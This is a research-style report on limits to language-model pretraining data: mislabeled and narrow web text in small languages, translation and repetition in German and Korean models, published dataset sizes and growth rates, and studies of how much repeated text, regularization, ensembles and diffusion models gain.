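This drop limits how selective developers can be. The developers of the open multilingual model *Apertus* (2025) applied quality filters only to the 20 languages with the most text and used the rest of FineWeb2 unchanged. Small languages therefore contribute less text, and a larger share of that text is low quality.

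### Why the usable supply is even smaller

Software labels the language of each page, and even a tiny error rate can leave a language that has little text with more mislabeled pages than real ones. HPLT 3.0 has 18 billion English documents. If the software mislabeled one in 100,000 of them as Māori, it would add 180,000 English documents to a Māori collection that had only 108,000 documents in the previous edition.

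Native or fluent speakers checked random samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages. For most languages, at most a few percent of the documents were in the wrong language. But the checks imply that 66 to 75 percent of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian, the share was 19 to 31 percent, and many of the mislabeled documents were in Spanish. Mislabeling Serbian as Bosnian may do limited harm, since the two languages are very similar.

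*CommonLID* (2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text in 109 languages and found that they still perform poorly on many of the languages. In examples from Common Crawl's announcement of the test set, *CommonLID* (2026), one identifier mistook an English citation about the names of Nigerian states for Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and French headings from a lodging review were labeled as Maltese.

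Text labeled with the correct language may still cover only a narrow range of subjects. In up to 25 of HPLT 3.0's language collections, especially those for African languages, more than half of the documents come from websites with biblical text. A model trained on these collections would get little text about football, banking or medicine.

Other languages get a substantial share of their online text from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8 percent of FineWeb2's pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 6.8 percent in Khmer, mostly from outlets under state control. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2 percent, because Chinese has far more pages from other sources.

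Machine translation is harder to measure. The speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 counted obvious machine translation as "unnatural" text, along with boilerplate and lists of search keywords, so the category doesn't measure machine translation alone. They put 24 to 30 percent of Czech documents in it, but one Czech reader marked 34 percent and another only 1 percent.

Many people also write online in a language other than the one they speak at home. Tagalog has several times as many speakers as Khmer, but each accounts for about 0.01 percent of Common Crawl's pages. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the Philippine internet is mostly in English, while Cambodians write online in Khmer.

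This habit can distort estimates based on the number of speakers. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts Tagalog at 0.76 percent of the whole web, 76 times its share of Common Crawl. The model behind this estimate assumes that the amount of content in a language roughly follows the number of its speakers online, then adjusts for factors such as traffic and internet access. The same model puts Chinese at 19 percent of the web, compared with less than 3 percent in OBDILCI's survey of popular sites. That survey is biased toward Western sites, so the true Chinese share could be much higher than 3 percent, but the model is weak evidence that it is as high as 19 percent.

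### Training on several languages or one

A model can learn arithmetic or world history from English text and use some of that knowledge in Basque, so developers usually train on many languages at once. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested multilingual training on models with 1.1 billion parameters. Using both English and Russian as the main languages gave a lower loss in most other languages than using either alone. Giving more of the training run to the smallest languages also reduced the loss in English, so including them doesn't necessarily make a model worse in its main language.

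Single-language models can still do better at grammar. Oepen and colleagues trained a separate small model, with about 275 million parameters, for each of 57 languages and tested whether it ranked a correct sentence above an ungrammatical one. The models averaged 93.5 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for mT5-base, a multilingual Google model of the same type, and 91.4 percent for its much larger version. The Basque model scored 97.4 percent. Part of this advantage may come from newer, cleaner data. The study left out languages with fewer than about 250,000 documents, a cutoff that would exclude Māori and Northern Sotho at the sizes given above.

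Knowledge and reasoning appear to need more text than grammar. In another experiment, Oepen and colleagues trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the text where a language had less. The Basque model went through its text about 31 times. Scores on the Basque and Galician tests did not rise steadily during training, so they dropped both languages from the comparison. The tests may have been too hard for such small models, but the result gives little reason to think that dozens of repetitions can replace new text.

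Better data selection can partly make up for having less text. In the seven remaining languages, the best models were trained on MADLAD-400, a 2023 dataset with 2.7 trillion non-English tokens. Models trained on HPLT 3.0, which has 13 trillion, came second. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the test measures each dataset's quality rather than its size. Oepen and colleagues could not explain why the older dataset produced better models.

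### Repetition and translation in a German model

German is among the languages with the most text after English, yet developers have to stretch its text too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters, funded by the German government and trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The appendix lists every source, and the first and longest training phase used the following German text:

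| German source | Unique tokens (billion) | Planned epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs | 178 | 2 |
| Openly licensed text | 155 | 1 |
| Licensed newspaper and trade-press archives | 150 | 2 |
| Machine-translated web pages | 117 | 2 |
| Top tenth of German web text by quality | 61 | 8.4 |
| Wikipedia, translated reasoning and other synthetic text | 50 | 2 |

The plan repeated about 710 billion unique tokens to produce 1.66 trillion, or 7.2 percent of the phase. The run stopped after about 20 trillion of the planned 23 trillion tokens, so the model probably saw the best web pages about seven times instead of the planned 8.4. A later section covers how much a model learns from each further epoch.

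In the second phase, the developers raised the German share to 15 percent and switched to a newer web collection, whose best tenth had 291 billion tokens. They also added 571 billion tokens translated from selected English web pages. These translations made up 59 percent of the German text in the phase.

Soofi S scored 5.9 points higher on German tests than Apertus, the next-best fully open model in the comparison, although Apertus has 70 billion parameters. But the second phase included paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, repeated ten times. Droste and colleagues also disclosed that some test material had contaminated this data and withdrew a group of results. The remaining scores show that the training method works as a whole, but they do not separate the effects of repetition, translation and the PDFs.

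*Motif 3* puts additional emphasis on Korean, which accounts for 0.84 percent of Common Crawl's pages, according to M-GATE. If Korean's share of tokens is similar, the archive has about 0.7 to 1.1 trillion unique Korean tokens, of which perhaps 0.1 to 0.4 trillion would pass the usual quality filters. One epoch of the filtered text would supply at most about 3 percent of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion training tokens. A much larger Korean share would require repetition, translation or sources outside Common Crawl.

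### Making new text in small languages

Machine translation can multiply the supply of text in a small language. Oepen and colleagues translated 28 billion tokens of educational English web text into 36 languages, producing about a trillion tokens. Translating another 100 billion English tokens added 2.3 trillion. Split evenly, the combined 3.3 trillion tokens would give each language about 90 billion, nearly 30 times as many as HPLT 3.0 has in Basque. First experiments with small models gave encouraging benchmark results, but the researchers want larger studies that also test the quality of the language.

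Translation works best for languages that already have good translation software. The 36 languages are nearly all European, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. Maltese is included even though it has only 0.003 percent of Common Crawl's pages, and M-GATE credits European Union investment for the language's high-quality translated text. Translated pages keep the subjects of the originals, so a model could learn fluent Basque from them but little about Basque towns or politics.

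Transcribed speech would be more original, and it is the most promising source of text for languages that people rarely write. At an ordinary speaking pace, transcripts from a talk radio station broadcasting around the clock would match Northern Sotho's 5.3 million words in about a month. But the transcription software must first be trained on recordings in the language that people have transcribed accurately.

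PDFs and scanned books can also provide text in these languages. The German PDFs in Soofi S had nearly three times as many unique tokens as the best tenth of its first web collection. FinePDFs also covers many small languages, though it probably has little text in some of them. Recovering more text from printed pages requires OCR software that can read the language's script.

### Consent

More text in a language does not necessarily benefit its speakers. A company can collect their writing without asking, train a model on it and sell them access to the result. Speakers who published stories or religious texts for their own community may also object to outsiders using them. Oepen and colleagues argue, however, that small languages are under pressure in the digital age and that better language technology can help them.

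Their dataset leaves out pages whose site owners asked crawlers to stay away, and they accept requests to remove text. But these measures give control to whoever runs a website. Where much of a language's text comes from state media or religious publishers, those publishers' permission is weak evidence of what other speakers want.

Community projects give speakers a more direct role. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged its bias toward English, wrote that languages and their content ultimately belong to the communities that use them, and invited speakers to suggest websites for its crawler. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, reported that 67 people had helped add more than 4,700 addresses. The list is small, but the crawler can follow links from each address to more pages.

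Common Crawl and its partners built CommonLID, a set of web text labeled by language, partly through events with Masakhane and SEACrowd, which represent African and Southeast Asian language communities. Participants labeled text in their own languages, and Common Crawl invited all of them to be co-authors of the paper, which has 97 co-authors. Their labels can help correct the language identification errors that fill small collections with text in the wrong languages. The speakers still have no control over who trains on the pages they contribute, because anyone can download Common Crawl's archive.

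## How fast training datasets have grown

How soon a training run could outgrow these supplies depends on how fast datasets are growing. Developers have published the sizes of many datasets since 2020, but rarely with enough detail to tell how much of the text was new or who wrote it.

### Published sizes

| Model | Date | Tokens (trillion) | What the figure counts | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
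| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | Tokens processed | No |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | Tokens processed | No |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | Tokens processed | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | Tokens processed | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | Tokens processed, from a collection of 30 | Unclear |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | Tokens processed | Yes, amount unclear |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | Tokens processed | Yes, amount unclear |
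| Solar Open | January 2026 | 19.7 | Size of the dataset | Yes, about 4.5 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | Tokens processed | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | Tokens processed, from a collection of more than 32 | Unclear |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | Tokens processed | Yes, amount unclear |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 | Size of the dataset | Yes, about 10 |

Epoch AI's public list of models, with their dates, dataset sizes and training compute, covers most of the table up to 2025. The figures for GLM-5 and Qwen3 come from *CypherTurn* (2026) and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), two papers that report experiments on other developers' models.

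The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Such figures normally count all tokens processed, including repeats. Few developers also report the number of unique tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* comes close to doing so by giving both the size of the collection and the length of each training run. The two are nearly equal, so the Pro model was probably trained on most of its text only once.

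The size of a dataset can differ greatly from the number of tokens a model is trained on, as it does for Llama 4. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for both Scout and Maverick, although Meta's figure for Scout is about 40 trillion. Both models have 17 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI puts their training compute at 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick. Dividing compute by six times the number of active parameters gives 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The 30 trillion is therefore the size of the shared dataset, and Scout was trained on about 1.3 passes through it, while Maverick was trained on less than one. Some of the tokens represent images, because the models are multimodal.

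The totals increasingly include text that people did not write. At most 12 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in *K2-Horizon* came from people, less than Llama 3's total two and a half years earlier. The company Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for the Korean model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), and synthetic text made up as much as 64 percent of the data in the later training phases. Kimi K2's developers used models to get more out of their best human text, partly by rewriting it. DeepSeek has not said how much synthetic text it used for V4, only that it filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

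DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the largest 2026 figure in the table. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a month later and may have been a bigger training run, but its launch post (Kimi, 2026) gives a parameter count of 2.8 trillion and no token count.

### What developers withhold

Dataset size is one of the few things that developers of open models usually publish. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every decision against the sources.

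| Criterion | Releases that met it (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 37 |
| Methods of acquiring the data | 19 |
| Largest public datasets used | 9 |
| Mix of subjects or types of website | 3 |
| Mix of languages | 2 |
| Compute used for the final run | 2 |
| Outside party with access to the data | 0 |

The sample overstates how much the industry discloses, because it includes only models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no token counts for their flagship models. The sample also includes 14 releases from projects that share their code and data. Of the other 27, 23 gave a dataset size but only five fully described how they acquired the data, a criterion that covers text written by models. Developers can also meet the size criterion without separating unique tokens from repeats, which is why so many entries in the table of sizes are unclear.

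The compute criterion is also strict. Meta gave a compute budget for Llama 3.1 but failed the criterion because it did not explain how it had measured or estimated the figure. The low count for compute is therefore partly due to incomplete explanations rather than secrecy.

Newer releases often disclose less than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. For the first Llama, Meta named seven sources and their shares, such as 67 percent from Common Crawl and 4.5 percent from books. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. Those categories don't show how much of the public web Meta had already used.

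### Estimating a dataset from its compute

If a developer does not give a token count, outsiders can estimate it by dividing the training compute by six times the number of parameters (D = C/6N, rearranged from C = 6ND). Llama 3.1's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 405 billion parameters give 15.6 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's figure of 16 trillion. This is an easy case, because Meta published both inputs and may have used the same formula to calculate the budget.

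The size of the training dataset for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, is hard to determine. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens without giving a derivation, but the number seems to have been calculated by dividing training compute by six times the number of active parameters. Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, and the model has 5.1 billion active parameters, which gives 160 trillion tokens.

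The figure of 150 trillion tokens is too uncertain to count as a disclosure, partly because it relies on an estimate of compute. OpenAI said that the training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the usual numerical precision, an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the upper limit for the run is 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that the chips ran at about two-thirds of their maximum speed. At a more typical 40 percent, the token estimate falls to about 98 trillion, and it would fall further if some of the hours went to reinforcement learning. The same formula gives only about 25 trillion tokens for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released at the same time.

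For most closed models, the number of parameters is unknown too, so outsiders have to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters, r, and use D = √(rC/6). If a company trained a model with ten times Llama 3.1's compute, the run would process 36 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20, but 206 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 670 tokens per active parameter.

Kimi K3 falls between these cases. It has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot would have trained it on about 50 trillion tokens if it kept K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter, or about 70 trillion if it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio. The launch post contains no evidence favoring either ratio.

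### How researchers fit a growth rate

If datasets grow by the same factor g every year, then D = D₀ × g^t, where t is the time in years. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line:

log₁₀ D = log₁₀ D₀ + t × log₁₀ g

Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Epoch AI's later data page gives a factor of 3.7. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 80 and the second to nearly 700. Researchers estimate these rates by plotting the logarithm of each model's dataset size against its release date and fitting a line by least squares. A slope of 0.38 means that datasets grow by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year, and a slope of 0.57 means a factor of 3.7.

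The published growth rate of 3.7 times a year almost certainly describes all notable models, large and small. The page does not explain its fit, but it lists the models. A line through all of the roughly 200 language entries with a dataset size, from 2010 to August 2025, gives growth of about 3.6 times a year.

Using all models makes the trend line steeper because the early entries include many academic experiments on tiny standard datasets. Of the 16 entries from 2017, 11 used fewer than five million words. By 2025, the smallest entry used three trillion. Much of that increase comes from a change in the kind of model listed, rather than from growth in the biggest training runs.

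Keeping only the largest dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 gives a growth rate of about 2.2, or 2.6 with the doubtful gpt-oss-120b included. The 2.4 from Villalobos and colleagues lies between these, so the two published rates probably differ mostly because each fit includes different models. The growth of the largest datasets matters more for predicting when a single run will use up the stock, so 2.4 is the better guide.

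The list also mixes units. Meta trained both Llama 2 models in the list on the same two trillion tokens, but one appears as 1.5 trillion and the other as 2 trillion, apparently because someone converted the first to words. A few multimodal entries count images. Errors of this size hardly change the trend across a more than millionfold increase, but they can distort a comparison of two models.

The choice of dates affects the growth rate more. Datasets grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3, 3.2 from Chinchilla to Llama 3, and 2.2 from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

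### Growth since 2024

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It is a convenient starting point for testing the trend because Villalobos and colleagues published their revised forecast that year.

| Date | Trend at 2.4 times a year (trillion tokens) | Largest published figure so far (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| April 2025 | 36 | 40 |
| April 2026 | 86 | 40 |
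| December 2026 | 155 | 40 |

For the first year, the forecast was almost exactly right. Qwen3 had the predicted 36 trillion tokens, and Scout had slightly more. No later published figure in the table of sizes is larger than these. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion in June 2026 is about a third of what the trend predicts for that month. Kimi K3 would also be below the trend at 50 to 70 trillion. Only the estimate for gpt-oss-120b is above it.

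### Why published datasets stopped growing

The developers who publish token counts are no longer training the largest models. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion), a quarter of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 each used less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot's technical report, as summarized in the article on Kimi K3, similarly argues that open developers have scaled up reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models, but have hardly scaled up pretraining.

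A trend based on the largest runs should not hold for developers whose compute has stopped growing. If closed developers kept increasing their compute, their datasets may well have reached 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, and no published figure would show it. This is probably the main reason for the gap.

Better data could also reduce the need for more data. DeepSeek says it improved the quality of its data for V4, and Kimi reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2, partly through better data. But DeepSeek still more than doubled its token count between V3 and V4, so it evidently found additional text worth using. The smaller V4 model, Flash, took less compute than V3 but processed 32 trillion tokens, and it beat the updated V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters.

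Reinforcement learning competes with pretraining for compute and needs little new human text. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run code, for K3's reinforcement learning and testing. By the square-root rule, however, moving half of a budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the compute-optimal dataset by only 29 percent. Reinforcement learning would have to take about 85 percent of the budget to account for a drop from 86 trillion to 33 trillion tokens.

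Real scarcity is harder to rule out. The filtered web is still larger than any published dataset, but most open developers depend on Common Crawl, which has 80 to 130 trillion unique tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of those are usable, these developers have between 8 and 52 trillion to work with, and the largest published datasets fall inside this range. Developers with their own crawlers, such as Google, would reach the limit later.

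The amount of synthetic text suggests the same thing, though developers also generate text for other reasons, such as teaching a model to reason in steps. Upstage cites a shortage of good Korean text; it had 1.1 trillion Korean tokens, including any synthetic text. For English, the published figures cannot show whether open developers stopped at 30 to 40 trillion tokens because they ran short of good text or because they didn't need more for the compute they had.

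## What repeated or rewritten text is worth

A developer who runs short of human text can get more tokens by training on the same text again or having a model rewrite it. How many fresh tokens the extra tokens can replace depends heavily on the model's size and how the developer trains it.

### The four-epoch rule

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of repetition, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied how many of those tokens were unique. They shuffled the text after every epoch and measured the loss on text the models had never seen.

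In the largest comparison in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion unique tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. Scores on language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four passes through the data, and that became the field's rule of thumb for how many times to repeat it.

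To predict what happens with more epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up all the passes gives, to a close approximation, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. R\* is a constant that sets how slowly repeats lose value. A value of about 15 fit the training runs best, which makes each pass worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

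Suppose a developer has 10 trillion unique tokens. Four epochs give 10 + 150 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 37 trillion tokens of effective data. Forty epochs give 10 + 150 × (1 − e^(−39/15)), or about 149 trillion.

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillion) | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Average value of a repeated token | Effective data from the last epoch (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
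| 4 | 40 | 37 | 0.91 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

For the same model, 40 epochs take ten times as much compute as four but give only four times as much effective data. By this formula, the total cannot exceed U × (1 + R\*), or 160 trillion tokens, however many epochs are used.

### When repetition does harm

In the formula, more epochs always help at least a little, but in practice a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorizes particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this when the loss of a 44-epoch run began to rise partway through. They left such failures out of the formula because they expected developers could prevent them.

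Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla equation. The simplest version of the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. They fitted it to hundreds of runs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and it also matched the 2023 runs better than the 2023 formula did.

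The two equations recommend different ways to spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that epochs should grow slightly faster than parameters. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, their formula recommends a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new equation recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

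Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs, so repeated text keeps its value longer when models are overtrained.

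Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of text is fixed, but not when it grows in proportion to model size. On a fixed set of one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near four at every size. A developer who keeps building larger models after the supply of text stops growing should therefore expect to use fewer epochs each time.

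The order in which text is repeated matters too. Repeating each chunk of a dataset several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with making full passes, whereas shuffling the chunks within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. Code could also be repeated fewer times than prose before the loss rose. In small models trained for 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code had risen well above its lowest point, but the loss on books had not risen.

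Many developers, including those of the German model Soofi S, repeat only their best text. When Chai and Xiong drew half of a training run's tokens from a subset seen twice, the harm to the model was close to zero. When the subset was seen eight times, the harm was small but measurable at every model size. Extreme repetition of even a tiny part of the data is much worse. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times significantly degraded the model.

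### Regularization and ensembles

Regularization means any change to training that discourages memorizing. The most common form is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. A pattern that recurs across many documents keeps pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, while what the model learned from a single passage tends to fade.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even at the best number of epochs for each. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

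They then trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble usually predicts better than its members because each has learned somewhat different patterns. The table below gives the data efficiency, or how many times more unique text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best model or ensemble trained |
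|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The 3.75 in the last column comes from an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, since every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute through distillation, which trains a new model on the output of existing ones. A single distilled model with 300 million parameters kept 83 percent of the gain from an ensemble of eight models of that size.

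They also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain came from better settings. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used standard settings, and processing fewer tokens per update alone raised a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

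Two papers from June 2026 built on these results. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice at every step, once intact and once with random words hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build an ensemble with less training. The researchers used the setting of Slowrun, a challenge to train the best model on 100 million tokens with almost no limit on compute. They raised and lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) in cycles of two epochs and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, rather than starting every model from scratch. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. The method needed about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble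 trained for 256.

Mandal and colleagues reached a data efficiency of 12.9 with 960 epochs in total, up from about 12 at 256 epochs. They used a different reference training recipe from Kim and colleagues, so the 12.9 and the 5.17 are not directly comparable.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that earlier advice could make models worse as compute increased. They predicted that the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues, applied to 100 million tokens, would reach its lowest loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and give higher losses beyond that. They then fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of the run, and added ensembles. With these changes, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

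| Study | Unique tokens (million) | Largest single model (parameters) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200, with tests up to 1,600 | 1.4 billion | 5.17 times the data efficiency of ordinary training |
| Xu and colleagues | 100, with tests up to 400 | 1.4 billion | 1.3 times the data efficiency of strong weight decay alone |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 | 1.8 billion | 12.9 times the data efficiency of a reference recipe |
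| Baron and colleagues | 100, with tests from 25 to 400 | 398 million | 14 percent lower perplexity than the earlier recipe |

### From 200 million tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their main experiment, which is close to the total for a language such as Māori, with about 170 million tokens in the HPLT collection. For such a language, these are full-scale results. A developer with 10 trillion tokens has 50,000 times as much text as the experiment used.

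Kim and colleagues argue that the gain should persist. From 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for ordinary training, strong weight decay and ensembles, which implies a constant multiplier. But that is only an eightfold range, and most points on their curves are extrapolations.

Compute is a bigger obstacle. The ensemble of five models had 35 parameters for every unique token, while a Chinchilla-style model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. Training the ensemble for about 16 epochs took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. An ensemble with the same proportions and 10 trillion tokens would have 350 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 9,000 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1. A smaller ensemble would be feasible but would probably gain less, because a model with fewer parameters per token overfits less.

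The thirtyfold increase in weight decay is also specific to very large models trained on very little text. Baron and colleagues fitted a rule in which the best weight decay rises with the number of parameters and epochs but falls with the amount of unique text. If parameters and unique text both increase tenfold, the best weight decay drops to about a third.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much more pessimistic about repeating text for large models. They kept the 2023 formula but let R\* vary, and found that it falls as models grow. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R\* of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model, the largest they trained. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, it gives about 0.6, so even unlimited repetition would help only as much as having about 60 percent more fresh text.

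The large 2023 comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues gives a rough check on this extrapolation. With 8.7 billion parameters and four epochs of 44 billion tokens, they measured a loss 0.5 percent higher than with fresh text. The equation of Qin and colleagues predicts an increase of about 2 percent. The two studies used different text and training settings, but the equation probably overstates how quickly repeated text loses value in large models.

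Qin and colleagues also found that repeats are worth less in models trained on more tokens per parameter, which is the opposite of what Chai and Xiong found. Chai and Xiong's result seems more trustworthy because they calculated the value of a repeat from measured losses, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted equation, where a small error in the loss can become a large error in the value. If Chai and Xiong's rule held for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, repeated text would keep at least half its value for about 13 epochs. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the 300 tokens per parameter they tested, and none of their models were mixtures of experts.

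About four epochs is the best-supported figure for large models. The scientific model Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, also kept improving over 4.25 epochs, though its developers had no matching run on fresh text for comparison. Even the 44 billion tokens in the 2023 comparison are less than half a percent of 10 trillion, so using four epochs with 10 trillion tokens is a reasonable bet, not an established result. The evidence for a fivefold gain from regularization and ensembles is much weaker at that scale.

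### Diffusion language models

Nearly all large language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model is trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts those from the visible tokens on both sides. Different tokens are hidden in each epoch, so a repeated passage gives the model new predictions to learn from.

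In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs and the diffusion models at 500. They estimated an R\* of about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for autoregressive models. In the example of 10 trillion tokens seen 40 times, the higher R\* would raise the effective data from 149 trillion tokens to 385 trillion. However, earlier studies found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute to match autoregressive models on fresh text.

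In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage with more text. A diffusion model with one billion parameters trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens. In a larger experiment, they trained two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests.

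Other researchers doubted that diffusion itself was responsible. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and tested them on six common benchmarks.

| Type of model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with random tokens hidden from the input | 48.0 |
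| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, with dropout | 51.3 |

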